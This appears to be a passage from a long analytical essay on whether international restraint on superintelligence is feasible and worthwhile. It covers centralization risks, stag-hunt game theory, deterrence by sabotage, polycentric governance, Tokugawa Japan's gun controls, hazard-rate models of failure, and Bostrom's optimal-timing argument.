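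A would-be tyrant must first gain control of much of the world, which is extremely hard. *Stable totalitarianism* describes the whole path as unlikely for this reason, but one route it lists is taking over an existing world government. A global enforcement agency with its own surveillance and weapons could offer a similar shortcut.

Carlsmith explains why international restraint tends to centralize AI development, even when nobody wants it to. Within a country, a regulator can approve a product without making it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. An AI company could likewise show its safety evidence to a government office that kept the details from competitors.

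Rival countries have no regulator that both trust. If an American company gave its methods to an international body, officials in Washington would expect the body's Chinese staff to pass them on, and a secret Chinese project could then use them. The governments could avoid this by sharing all their methods in a joint project, or one of them could become strong enough to decide for everyone. Either way, the same organization would judge which AI systems were safe and control the most powerful ones. A simple halt, with no procedure for approving new systems, would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith thinks it would leave no good way to end the restraint when safety improved.

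An organization in that position could build what it forbids to others. It would have the chips and the researchers, and it could plausibly claim to need a stronger system to catch violators. With every rival project closed, it would be under less pressure to hurry than today's companies are, but it would also have no competitors if it succeeded.

*AI pause will likely backfire* concludes that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. This is a serious objection to a ban meant to last for centuries, but a much weaker one to an agreement of a few years that relies mainly on tracking chips. Carlsmith points out that unrestrained development could also concentrate power if one company or government got far ahead. A delay might give people time to prepare checks against that.

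As safeguards, he suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and including sunset clauses, which end an arrangement on a fixed date unless its members renew it. Sunset clauses would make it harder for an authority to entrench itself, although restraint could also lapse at each renewal date. They therefore suit a delay until safety research succeeds but conflict with permanent prevention.

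Governments have sometimes turned temporary moratoriums on technology into indefinite legal bans. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (a co-founder of Mechanize, not the MIRI researcher Peter Barnett) contrasts these cases with moratoriums that were soon lifted, such as scientists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. He thinks an indefinite pause on AI would probably do more harm than good, and worries that a campaign for a general pause could produce one.

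### A race in which both sides would rather wait

Concentrated power would be unnecessary if the main competitors held back because each wanted to. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together and either can catch a hare alone, so each prefers to hunt the stag as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

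He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. Each country's leaders expect a 50% chance of human extinction if they build it first and a 60% chance if their rival does. If humanity survives, they expect whichever country built it first to dominate the world order. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the survivors live in a world order somewhere between the two countries' preferred outcomes.

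To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose each country values extinction at 0, a world it dominates at 100, a world its rival dominates at 50 and a shared world at 75. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives the average result for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 90% × 75 = 67.5 | 40% × 50 = 20 |
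| Rush | 50% × 100 = 50 | Average of 50 and 20 = 35 |

A country does best by copying its rival. Rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk if the rival is holding back, and winning isn't worth that much added risk. With these values, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. Leaders can therefore cause a race by repeatedly insisting that the rival is bound to cheat.

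The result depends on how much each side hates losing. If a government regarded its rival's victory as no better than extinction, that outcome would count as 0 and the shared world as 50. Holding back together would then be worth 45, less than the 50 from rushing alone, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. Carlsmith adds that a leader who does not believe in the danger may rush anyway, and such a leader would not want an agreement either.

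Governments also have less reason to trust each other when they cannot see each other's work. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was complying, and whether Beijing would stop while American companies were ahead. Chip inspections could give each government some confidence. But research needs less equipment, so both might continue it in secret even if they would prefer that nobody did, and Carlsmith thinks this hidden race could limit how long an agreement lasts.

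More competitors make the stag hunt much harder. Suppose the values in the table stay the same and a single rival rushing would spoil the benefit of waiting. If each rival independently has a 95% chance of holding back, a country should wait only if it has 15 or fewer rivals. If the chance is 99%, the limit is 76. No agreement based only on mutual confidence could survive among thousands of groups, even if nearly all of them were sincere.

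### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states that do not trust each other might still be able to stop each other from seeking AI dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states threaten to sabotage any project with that aim. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with covert cyberattacks to damage a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data center.

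Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's AI project threatens other states whether or not its developers keep control of the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it might give the developers weapons that make everyone else's defenses useless. Other states therefore have a selfish reason to intervene, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project. They think this situation already exists among the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments state clearly what would provoke each level of response, allow some transparency into data centers and build them far from cities.

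The arrangement needs no world authority, since force stays divided among several states. But Carlsmith finds it dangerously unstable, partly because it depends on nobody developing a good defense against sabotage. A state that developed one, or that hid its project well enough, could proceed without interference.

It also becomes more dangerous as more states take part. With two states, there are two cases in which one might misjudge the other. With ten, there are 90, because each has to watch nine others. If each case had an independent 1% chance per year of leading to a mistaken attack (an invented figure), the yearly chance of at least one such attack would rise from about 2% with two states to about 60% with ten.

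Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect sabotage to deter terrorists, so for terrorists they propose nonproliferation measures of the kind Toner criticizes. A threat to destroy a billion-dollar data center would do little to deter a group that needs only a few rented computers. Once dangerous training became that cheap, the states that had deterred one another would also have to police everyone else, and they would need one another's help to do so inside their own borders.

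### Many overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people protect shared resources without a single ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes Törbel, a Swiss village whose farmers share mountain pastures. Since 1517 a village rule has forbidden anyone to send more cows up in summer than they can feed through the winter. Local officials fine violators and keep half of each fine, which gives them a reason to look for violations.

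Ostrom found that in communities that had lasted, members knew who was allowed to use the resource, helped make the rules, watched one another and punished first offenses lightly. In larger systems, local groups worked within regional ones. She later recommended such "polycentric" governance, with many independent centers of decision, for problems as large as climate change.

A similar arrangement for AI might combine national regulators, chip makers, insurers, professional associations and an international inspectorate. No single official could count on all of these bodies to cooperate with a secret project, and one body's mistake would not spread to all the others. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* similarly argues, against Bostrom, that different dangerous technologies allow different remedies and do not all require global surveillance.

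How well this would work depends on whether the bodies watch the same people. Bodies that oversee the same laboratory back one another up, like the layers of verification in the treaty designs, so adding more of them strengthens restraint. But if 50 countries each oversee only their own territory, and each has a 99% chance of preventing a dangerous project for a decade, the chance that all of them succeed is about 60%, and it falls with each country added. Developers would also move to the least careful country, as customers who want to avoid screening can move to a less careful DNA supplier.

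Törbel's farmers can also recover from mistakes. One extra cow does not destroy the pasture, so they have time to notice it, impose a small fine and adjust the rule. Light penalties for a first offense make no sense if that offense could end civilization. Ostrom's methods therefore suit the early steps toward a dangerous system, such as using unregistered chips or failing to report training runs, better than they suit the final step.

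### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868, is the usual example of restraint that lasted for centuries. Portuguese traders brought guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon learned to copy them. Guns helped decide the battle of Nagashino in 1575. Yet when American warships arrived in 1853, many Japanese soldiers still had matchlocks, early guns that European armies had abandoned more than a century earlier.

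Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made the story of Japan's retreat from guns famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In his account, the Tokugawa government gathered the gunsmiths in a few places from 1607 and required its permission for each order, then bought fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thinks this succeeded partly because the samurai saw the sword as the mark of their class and disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill an expert swordsman. The sea also made Japan hard to invade, so it could manage with fewer guns.

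Historians have corrected much of this picture. The shoguns never abolished guns. Regional lords kept them in their armories, and schools went on teaching marksmanship. David Howell has shown that many farmers had guns too, often with a license, and used them to scare boar and deer away from crops. A simpler explanation for the slow development of firearms is that Japan had very few battles after the government crushed the Shimabara rebellion in 1638, so armies had little reason to pay for better weapons.

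The corrected story is still relevant to AI, but as a case of limiting a technology's development and controlling its use rather than giving it up. It resembles the draft superintelligence treaty, which lets people keep existing models but stops them from training stronger ones. Force was concentrated in the Tokugawa government, as was a good deal of political authority. The government made regional lords spend about half their time in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. It also had some control over the supply of guns through the gunsmiths. Knowledge was less concentrated than force, authority or supply, because smiths across the country knew how to make a gun.

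Rulers maintained this restraint on a cheap technology for more than two centuries, far longer than any modern arms treaty has lasted. But they could survive violations. A farmer with an unlicensed matchlock was a nuisance, and even an armed rebellion did not end the regime.

Isolation mattered as much as force. In the 1630s the government banned Japanese people from leaving and restricted European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. No one in Japan could then gain much by developing better guns, but armies elsewhere kept improving theirs. After Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, some Japanese officials began to study Western artillery. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in July 1853, returned with a larger fleet the next year and obtained a treaty that opened two ports. Regional lords bought modern rifles, and some of these lords helped overthrow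 the shogunate in 1868.

An AI agreement that left out one capable country could end the same way. A worldwide one would have no outsiders to break it, so it might last longer than the Tokugawa system. But the people under it would have no foreign example to learn from and nobody abroad to help them if the authority became cruel. Caplan thinks these pressures keep totalitarian rule short.

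## Whether restraint that will fail one day is worth having

Restraint on AI may be useful while it lasts even if it later fails, and failure may not be certain. People who call it pointless expect it to end like Tokugawa Japan's limits on guns, which held for more than two centuries and then failed.

### When failure is certain

If *h*(*t*) is the hazard rate, or yearly chance of failure, at time *t*, the chance that restraint survives to time *T* is

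*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫*h*(*t*)d*t*),

where the integral adds up the hazard from the start to time *T*. If the hazards add up to 1, restraint has a 37% chance of having survived. If they add up to 5, the chance is below 1%. The table applies the formula to four invented cases, all of which start at 1% a year.

| How the hazard changes | Chance of lasting 25 years | 100 years | 500 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
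| Stays at 1% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Halves every 50 years | 81% | 58% | 49% | 49% |
| Falls to a half after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150, and so on | 82% | 58% | 30% | 0 |
| Doubles every ten years | 51% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0 |

If the risk of failure starts at 1% a year and doubles every decade, failure becomes more likely than not after about 25 years. If the risk instead halves every 50 years, restraint has about an even chance of never failing. In *Survival Strategies*, a paper on what it would take for anything from computer files to a civilization to last for ever, Eubanks (2008) converts an endless series of shrinking risks into the number of years at the starting risk that would be equally dangerous. By this measure, lasting for ever with a risk that halves every 50 years is no harder than lasting about 72 years at a constant 1%.

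A falling hazard does not make permanent restraint possible if it falls too slowly. In the third row of the table, the hazard keeps shrinking, but its running total still grows without limit. For the first century this case looks almost identical to the one in the row above, so even after a hundred years people might not be able to tell whether their restraint could be permanent.

The cryptographer Martin Hellman made the same argument about nuclear weapons in the 1980s. In *Nuclear War*, he compared deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who pulls the trigger once a day with one bullet in a 600-chambered revolver has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month and might live for years, but will certainly die if the game goes on. Hellman thought every small war, false alarm and stray missile was a pull of the trigger. He argued that halving the world's arsenals would only postpone the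 war, and that people had to change the thinking behind all of these risks.

In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) worked out when that conclusion holds. If the yearly chance of war falls by a constant proportion, the chance that war ever happens stays below 100%, whatever the starting risk. If the yearly chance never falls, or if the proportional reductions shrink at a constant rate, war eventually becomes certain. They found the rate of reduction especially important. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes an example from the physicist Richard Garwin. If the risk is 1% this year and each year's risk is 80% of the last, the chance that war ever happens is only 5%. If each year's risk is 99% of the last, that chance is about 63%.

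The Strategist's essay also objects to treating each year's risk as independent of earlier years. The risk of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before. A survivable AI accident might similarly lower the risk in later years, while it might rise if one government discovered that another had cheated.

Falling costs raise the hazard by adding actors. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which many actors could each use a civilization-ending technology. If a civilization would have an even chance of lasting 600 years with a constant number of actors, growth of 1% a year in that number cuts the 600 years to about 190. By the same reasoning, growth of 10% a year would cut it to about 43.

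The hazard can fall while costs fall only if each actor's chance of building the system shrinks faster than the number of actors grows. A strong taboo or better enforcement might achieve that. Neither would make restraint permanent if some small risk never went away because, as Eubanks points out, any constant yearly chance of total failure eventually becomes fatal. Adding a permanent 0.1% a year to the hazard that halves every 50 years would reduce the chance of lasting a thousand years from 49% to 18%, and the chance of lasting for ever to zero.

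The argument for inevitability therefore depends on how the hazard changes over centuries, which falling costs alone do not establish. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the hazard would halve every 50 years would have to allow about a 5% chance that restraint never fails. Those odds are poor for anyone who needs permanent prevention, but they mean that failure is not certain.

Most people who favor restraint want it to last only until researchers know how to build the system safely. Suppose that each year the researchers have a 3% chance of succeeding and restraint has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that they succeed before restraint fails is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, even though restraint would certainly fail eventually if the research never succeeded. If restraint's yearly chance of failing instead starts at 1% and doubles every ten years, the researchers still have about a 49%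 chance of succeeding first.

### What thirty years could buy

Suppose restraint is certain to fail after 30 years, and someone builds the dangerous system as soon as it does. Building it now would carry a 40% risk of ending humanity. Safety research lowers that risk by one percentage point a year. Other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, carry a combined 0.1% risk of ending humanity each year. All these numbers are invented, though the last is close to published guesses.

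If someone builds the system now, humanity has a 60% chance of surviving. If restraint delays it for 30 years, the risk from the system falls to 10%. Humanity has a 97% chance of surviving the wait and then a 90% chance of surviving the system, or about 87% overall. The restraint cuts the chance of extinction from 40% to 13%, even though it eventually fails.

The result depends on what happens to the risk during the delay.

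| When restraint fails | Chance of survival if the risk falls one point a year | If the risk stays at 40% | If the risk rises half a point a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After 5 years | 65% | 60% | 57% |
| After 10 years | 69% | 59% | 54% |
| After 30 years | 87% | 58% | 44% |

A 30-year delay in which nobody makes the system safer slightly reduces humanity's chances of survival, because people spend those years exposed to other dangers. To make up for that, safety research would only have to lower the risk from the system by about two percentage points over the whole 30 years.

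How much safer the system gets during a temporary restraint depends partly on how people plan to use the time. Carlsmith wants a restraint that still allows safety research on real AI systems, much of it done by AI, because human researchers are few and slow. He expects the early years of a delay to be the most valuable. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares would instead use the time to make some humans more intelligent, in the hope that those people could solve the problem. Carlsmith thinks most versions of that plan would need more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the method and then wait for the enhanced people to do the work. An eight-year restraint might therefore be long enough for his plan but too short for theirs.

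Even if slowing AI only delayed everyone's death by a few years, as in the objection Grace recorded, those years would be worth having. If AI were certain to kill everyone, a ten-year delay would give the world's eight billion people about 80 billion more years of life, less the years lost to ordinary deaths. Doctors likewise treat patients whose illness will eventually kill them, and a treatment that adds ten good years is considered a success.

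That comparison assumes, however, that building the system brings people no benefit. If a safe version could cure diseases, some people it could have saved would die during the delay.

### Counting only people now alive

The most detailed case against long delays focuses on the people who would die during them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He asks when people now alive should want it built, if each cares only about the length and quality of their own life. He leaves out future generations and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

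In his simplest model, the choice is between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the health of a 20-year-old indefinitely, he estimates they could expect to live about 1,400 years. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. By this measure, building superintelligence increases life expectancy unless the risk of extinction is above 97%.

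Bostrom notes that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In a later version of his model, he therefore gives less weight to each extra year as a life gets longer. This makes waiting more attractive but does not change the general pattern.

He also allows people to wait while safety improves. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe now and *r* the continuous rate at which that risk shrinks. The best time to launch is then

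*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this comes out negative. For a starting risk of 40%, the formula gives the following delays.

| Share of the remaining risk that each year of research removes | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 40% |
| 10% | 7 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.6 years | 1% |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. If the research is very slow, waiting does little good, so people might as well take the risk while they are alive to benefit. If it is very fast, the work is soon finished. In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is a few years at most.

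The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then test the system itself. He suggests that this rapid progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still fast work. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the point where the system is available quickly and then pause briefly.

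A treaty that stops training early would miss this productive period. But the pause Bostrom prefers requires the dangerous model to exist, so someone could steal it or its owner could lose patience.

Bostrom's model also implies that people have conflicting interests. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay further. But people do not always want what is good for them according to such a model. Haggstrom, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, calls arguing for faster AI development in present circumstances "abhorrent" and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Carlsmith observes that if Bostrom had described people's interests correctly, they should be obsessed with living to see superintelligence, and they clearly aren't.

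### Counting future generations

Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people would be a "glaring" moral omission in a decision that could end humanity. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, for humanity as a whole, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. On that view, deaths during a delay matter as much as deaths in any other year, but the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilization first.

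That loss is much smaller. In the 30-year example, waiting one year reduces the risk from AI by one percentage point. It also exposes humanity to a 0.1% chance of some other catastrophe. That catastrophe matters only in the 60% of cases where the launch would have gone well, so the loss is 0.06 points. For humanity as a whole, the benefit of the first year's delay is about 17 times the loss.

Under Bostrom's assumptions about people now alive, the same delay does them more harm than good. A 2.5% death rate in those 60% of cases is a loss of 1.5 percentage points, more than the one point gained, so they should want the system immediately. People who agree about every risk can therefore favor opposite policies, depending on which of the two approaches they use.

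Carlsmith also disputes Bostrom's death rate. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%, less than a third of Bostrom's figure. At that rate, 36 million people who could have lived would die during a one-year delay, while the reduction in risk would save an expected 80 million. So the delay would be worthwhile even for people now alive.

Each figure suits a different length of delay. Bostrom gets his by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average. This overstates how many will die in the next few years, because much of the world's population is young, so the case for a short delay is stronger than his numbers suggest. Carlsmith's figure is accurate for those years but becomes too low over several decades, as the same people grow old, so the case for a 40-year delay is weaker than it implies.

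*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a rule for when humanity should stop waiting to launch AGI. As Bostrom summarizes it, delay is worthwhile as long as safety improves proportionally faster than other dangers accumulate. In the example, the first year of delay raises the chance of a safe launch from 60% to 61%, a proportional gain of 1.7%, against a 0.1% loss from other dangers. If research later slowed until a year's work raised the chance only from 95% to 95.05%, waiting would no longer be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

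Carlsmith draws a similar conclusion about the conditions for ending a pause. He argues that requiring something close to proof that a system is safe, as some advocates of restraint want, could prolong civilization's exposure to other dangers for very little benefit. Overall, he thinks a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by at least a few years and possibly much longer. He is least sure of this if other risks would be rising at the same time, for example because weaker AI systems had made biological weapons easier to produce.

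The hazard formula applies to these other dangers too. If they stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years without superintelligence, and that chance would keep falling toward zero over longer periods. So if restraint is pointless because small yearly risks add up to certainty, the same reasoning applies to a world without superintelligence. A permanent ban would make sense only if superintelligence could never become safe enough, or if people found another way to reduce the other risks.

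### If later risks stay high

Both Bostrom and Carlsmith expect that a safe superintelligence could greatly reduce other dangers. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions the general idea behind that hope. He argues that people who believe humanity faces very high existential risk have less reason to believe that reducing it is astronomically important, because a civilization that survives one danger may soon meet another.

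Suppose humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence and then faces a constant 0.2% risk of extinction each year. It would last another 500 years on average. The 30-year delay raised the chance of surviving the arrival by 27 percentage points, so it adds about 137 years to humanity's expected future from then on. If the later risk were only one in a million a year, humanity would last another million years on average, and the same delay would add about 273,000 years, 2,000 times as much.

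Thorstad concludes that the claim that reducing current risks is astronomically valuable depends on the "time of perils" hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, and those who survive it will be almost completely safe from then on. He thinks the evidence for this hypothesis is weak. He accepts that reducing the risk may still be valuable, and 137 years of human life would justify a great deal of effort. His argument mainly affects how reducing risk compares with other good causes and with the harms of restraint. People might accept a surveillance state to protect a million years of civilization but not to protect a little over a century.

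Cheaper AI makes his point more pressing. The 30-year example assumes that humanity faces the dangerous system once. If restraint collapsed because many groups could afford to build it, each might take the same risk. With a 10% risk each time, humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving ten independent attempts. A delay is therefore worth much more if it ends with something that protects people from later builders, such as a safe method that everyone adopts, strong defenses or a trustworthy system that can stop dangerous ones.

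### Unused hardware and careless builders

Delay could also make the system more dangerous when it arrives. Improvements in chips and training methods can accumulate during a pause, creating what Bostrom calls an "overhang". When the pause ends, AI could advance explosively in a world that has no experience of living with the intermediate systems.

The overhang could be very large. If price-performance improved by 30% a year and training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same budget would buy about 900 times as much effective compute after five years. If restrictions on research also held the improvement in methods to 30% a year, it would buy about 14 times as much. Training methods would probably improve more slowly if nobody could test them on large models, and companies would have less reason to build data centers they could not fully use.

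A planned end to restraint could release the overhang gradually. A regulator could raise the legal limit in six steps, each allowing roughly three times as much effective compute as the last, and test the resulting models before going further. Carlsmith recommends something like this instead of one long pause followed by unrestricted development, and Plan A takes the same approach. But this works only while the regulator is still in control, because if a treaty collapses suddenly, everyone can use the whole overhang immediately.

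In the 30-year example, the overhang would have to add about 28 percentage points to the final risk before waiting became worse than building now. That might happen if hardware improved freely during a long delay. In the worst case Bostrom mentions, the pause holds until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and nobody can govern them any more. A shorter pause that ended while dangerous systems still needed a large data center could therefore be better than a longer one that ended afterwards.

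Another objection is that restraint stops only the people who obey it. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, since development might continue in secret, in the military or in the least cooperative countries. The first superintelligence would then come from those who cared least about the rules, who would probably care less about safety too.

Rivals can soon overtake a company that pauses alone. Suppose a careful company has a two-year lead over a reckless rival. The careful company's system carries a 40% risk, which falls by five points with each year of extra work, and the rival's would carry a 60% risk. If the company uses both years, it can launch at 30%. If it waits any longer, the world faces the rival's 60% instead. The pause is therefore worth having only until the rival is about to catch up, and only if the careful company's system can protect people from the rival's.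 Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself, but he notes that leading developers are now at most months apart.

An agreement that covers every leading developer can last longer, but it may also end with a reckless developer building the system. Whether the delay still helps depends on how much of the safety research done in the meantime that developer uses. In the 30-year example, a careful developer would face a 10% risk at the end. A reckless one could face a risk of up to 38%, and humanity would still be better off than if a careful developer had built the system at the start. Reckless developers are more likely to use safety methods that are public, cheap and easy to add to a system. If the methods were secret or made the system much less useful, reckless developers would not use them, and the delay might achieve little.

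Better safety methods could also tempt people to build sooner. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival have reason to accept greater risks than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a leader who would never accept a 40% chance of dying might accept 15% in return for ruling the world.

A pause can also come too early. If nothing happens afterwards, people may decide the warnings were false and refuse to pause again when it matters. A pause may instead last too long. Bostrom compares officials who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who always decides to enter the cold water a little later. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless postponement, but that a single world authority might keep postponing indefinitely.

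### What will happen and what should happen

*What if we just didn't build AGI?*, an essay by someone who had just finished a course on AI safety, complains that discussions of the subject treat AGI's arrival as an axiom. It describes two common attitudes, that people will probably build AGI despite the danger and that they should definitely build it because the future will be wonderful. The first is a prediction and the second is a judgment about what would be good, so either could be true without the other.

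The prediction does have some moral consequences. Many philosophers hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If humanity could not prevent superintelligence for ever, nobody would have a duty to do so, and a government that spent its whole budget trying would be wasting money. Certain failure would also weaken the case for any measure that is worthwhile only if restraint is permanent, such as a surveillance system whose harms would outweigh a few decades of protection.

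The eventual failure of restraint would not weaken the case for delay in the same way. Everyone dies eventually, and people still have good reason to avoid being killed today. Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence soon, which compares it to surgery, depends on this too, since it counts each additional year of life as valuable even though the patients will die one day with or without the surgery.

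Even if superintelligence is inevitable, people could still influence who builds it, what goals it has, whether anyone can correct it and whether humans keep any power afterwards. Humans might govern themselves with its help, live as its dependents or no longer exist.

A developer may say that somebody else will build the system anyway. If so, the developer's restraint may change little, but the claim is often about whether the system will exist, not when. In the 30-year example, launching the system a year earlier adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, even if another company would certainly have built it a year later. Carlsmith also mentions a reason for restraint that does not depend on the outcome. A developer might decide that it must not be the one that destroys humanity, whatever others do.

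Sutton gives no premise connecting his prediction that AI succession is inevitable with his view that we should accept it. He could argue that the successors would have richer lives than humans, or would value and continue what is best in human culture. But those would be reasons to welcome succession even if people could easily prevent it, and they would need their own evidence. Inevitability doesn't strengthen them, because a cruel successor, or one with no conscious experience, might be just as inevitable as a kind one.

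Someone could reply that acceptance is wiser because resisting the inevitable only makes people miserable. That may be good advice for people who can do nothing, as it sometimes is for the dying, but it is advice about how to feel and does not show that the outcome is good. It would also be bad advice to give too early, since people who still have thirty years to make the system safer would stop trying while their efforts could matter.

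Carlsmith doubts that never building superintelligence is a real option, because he thinks any restraint will be too imperfect to last. He also thinks that never building it would be a serious mistake. He still supports restraint, wants governments to prepare for it now, and hopes the extra time will let humanity survive the arrival of superintelligence with human power intact.
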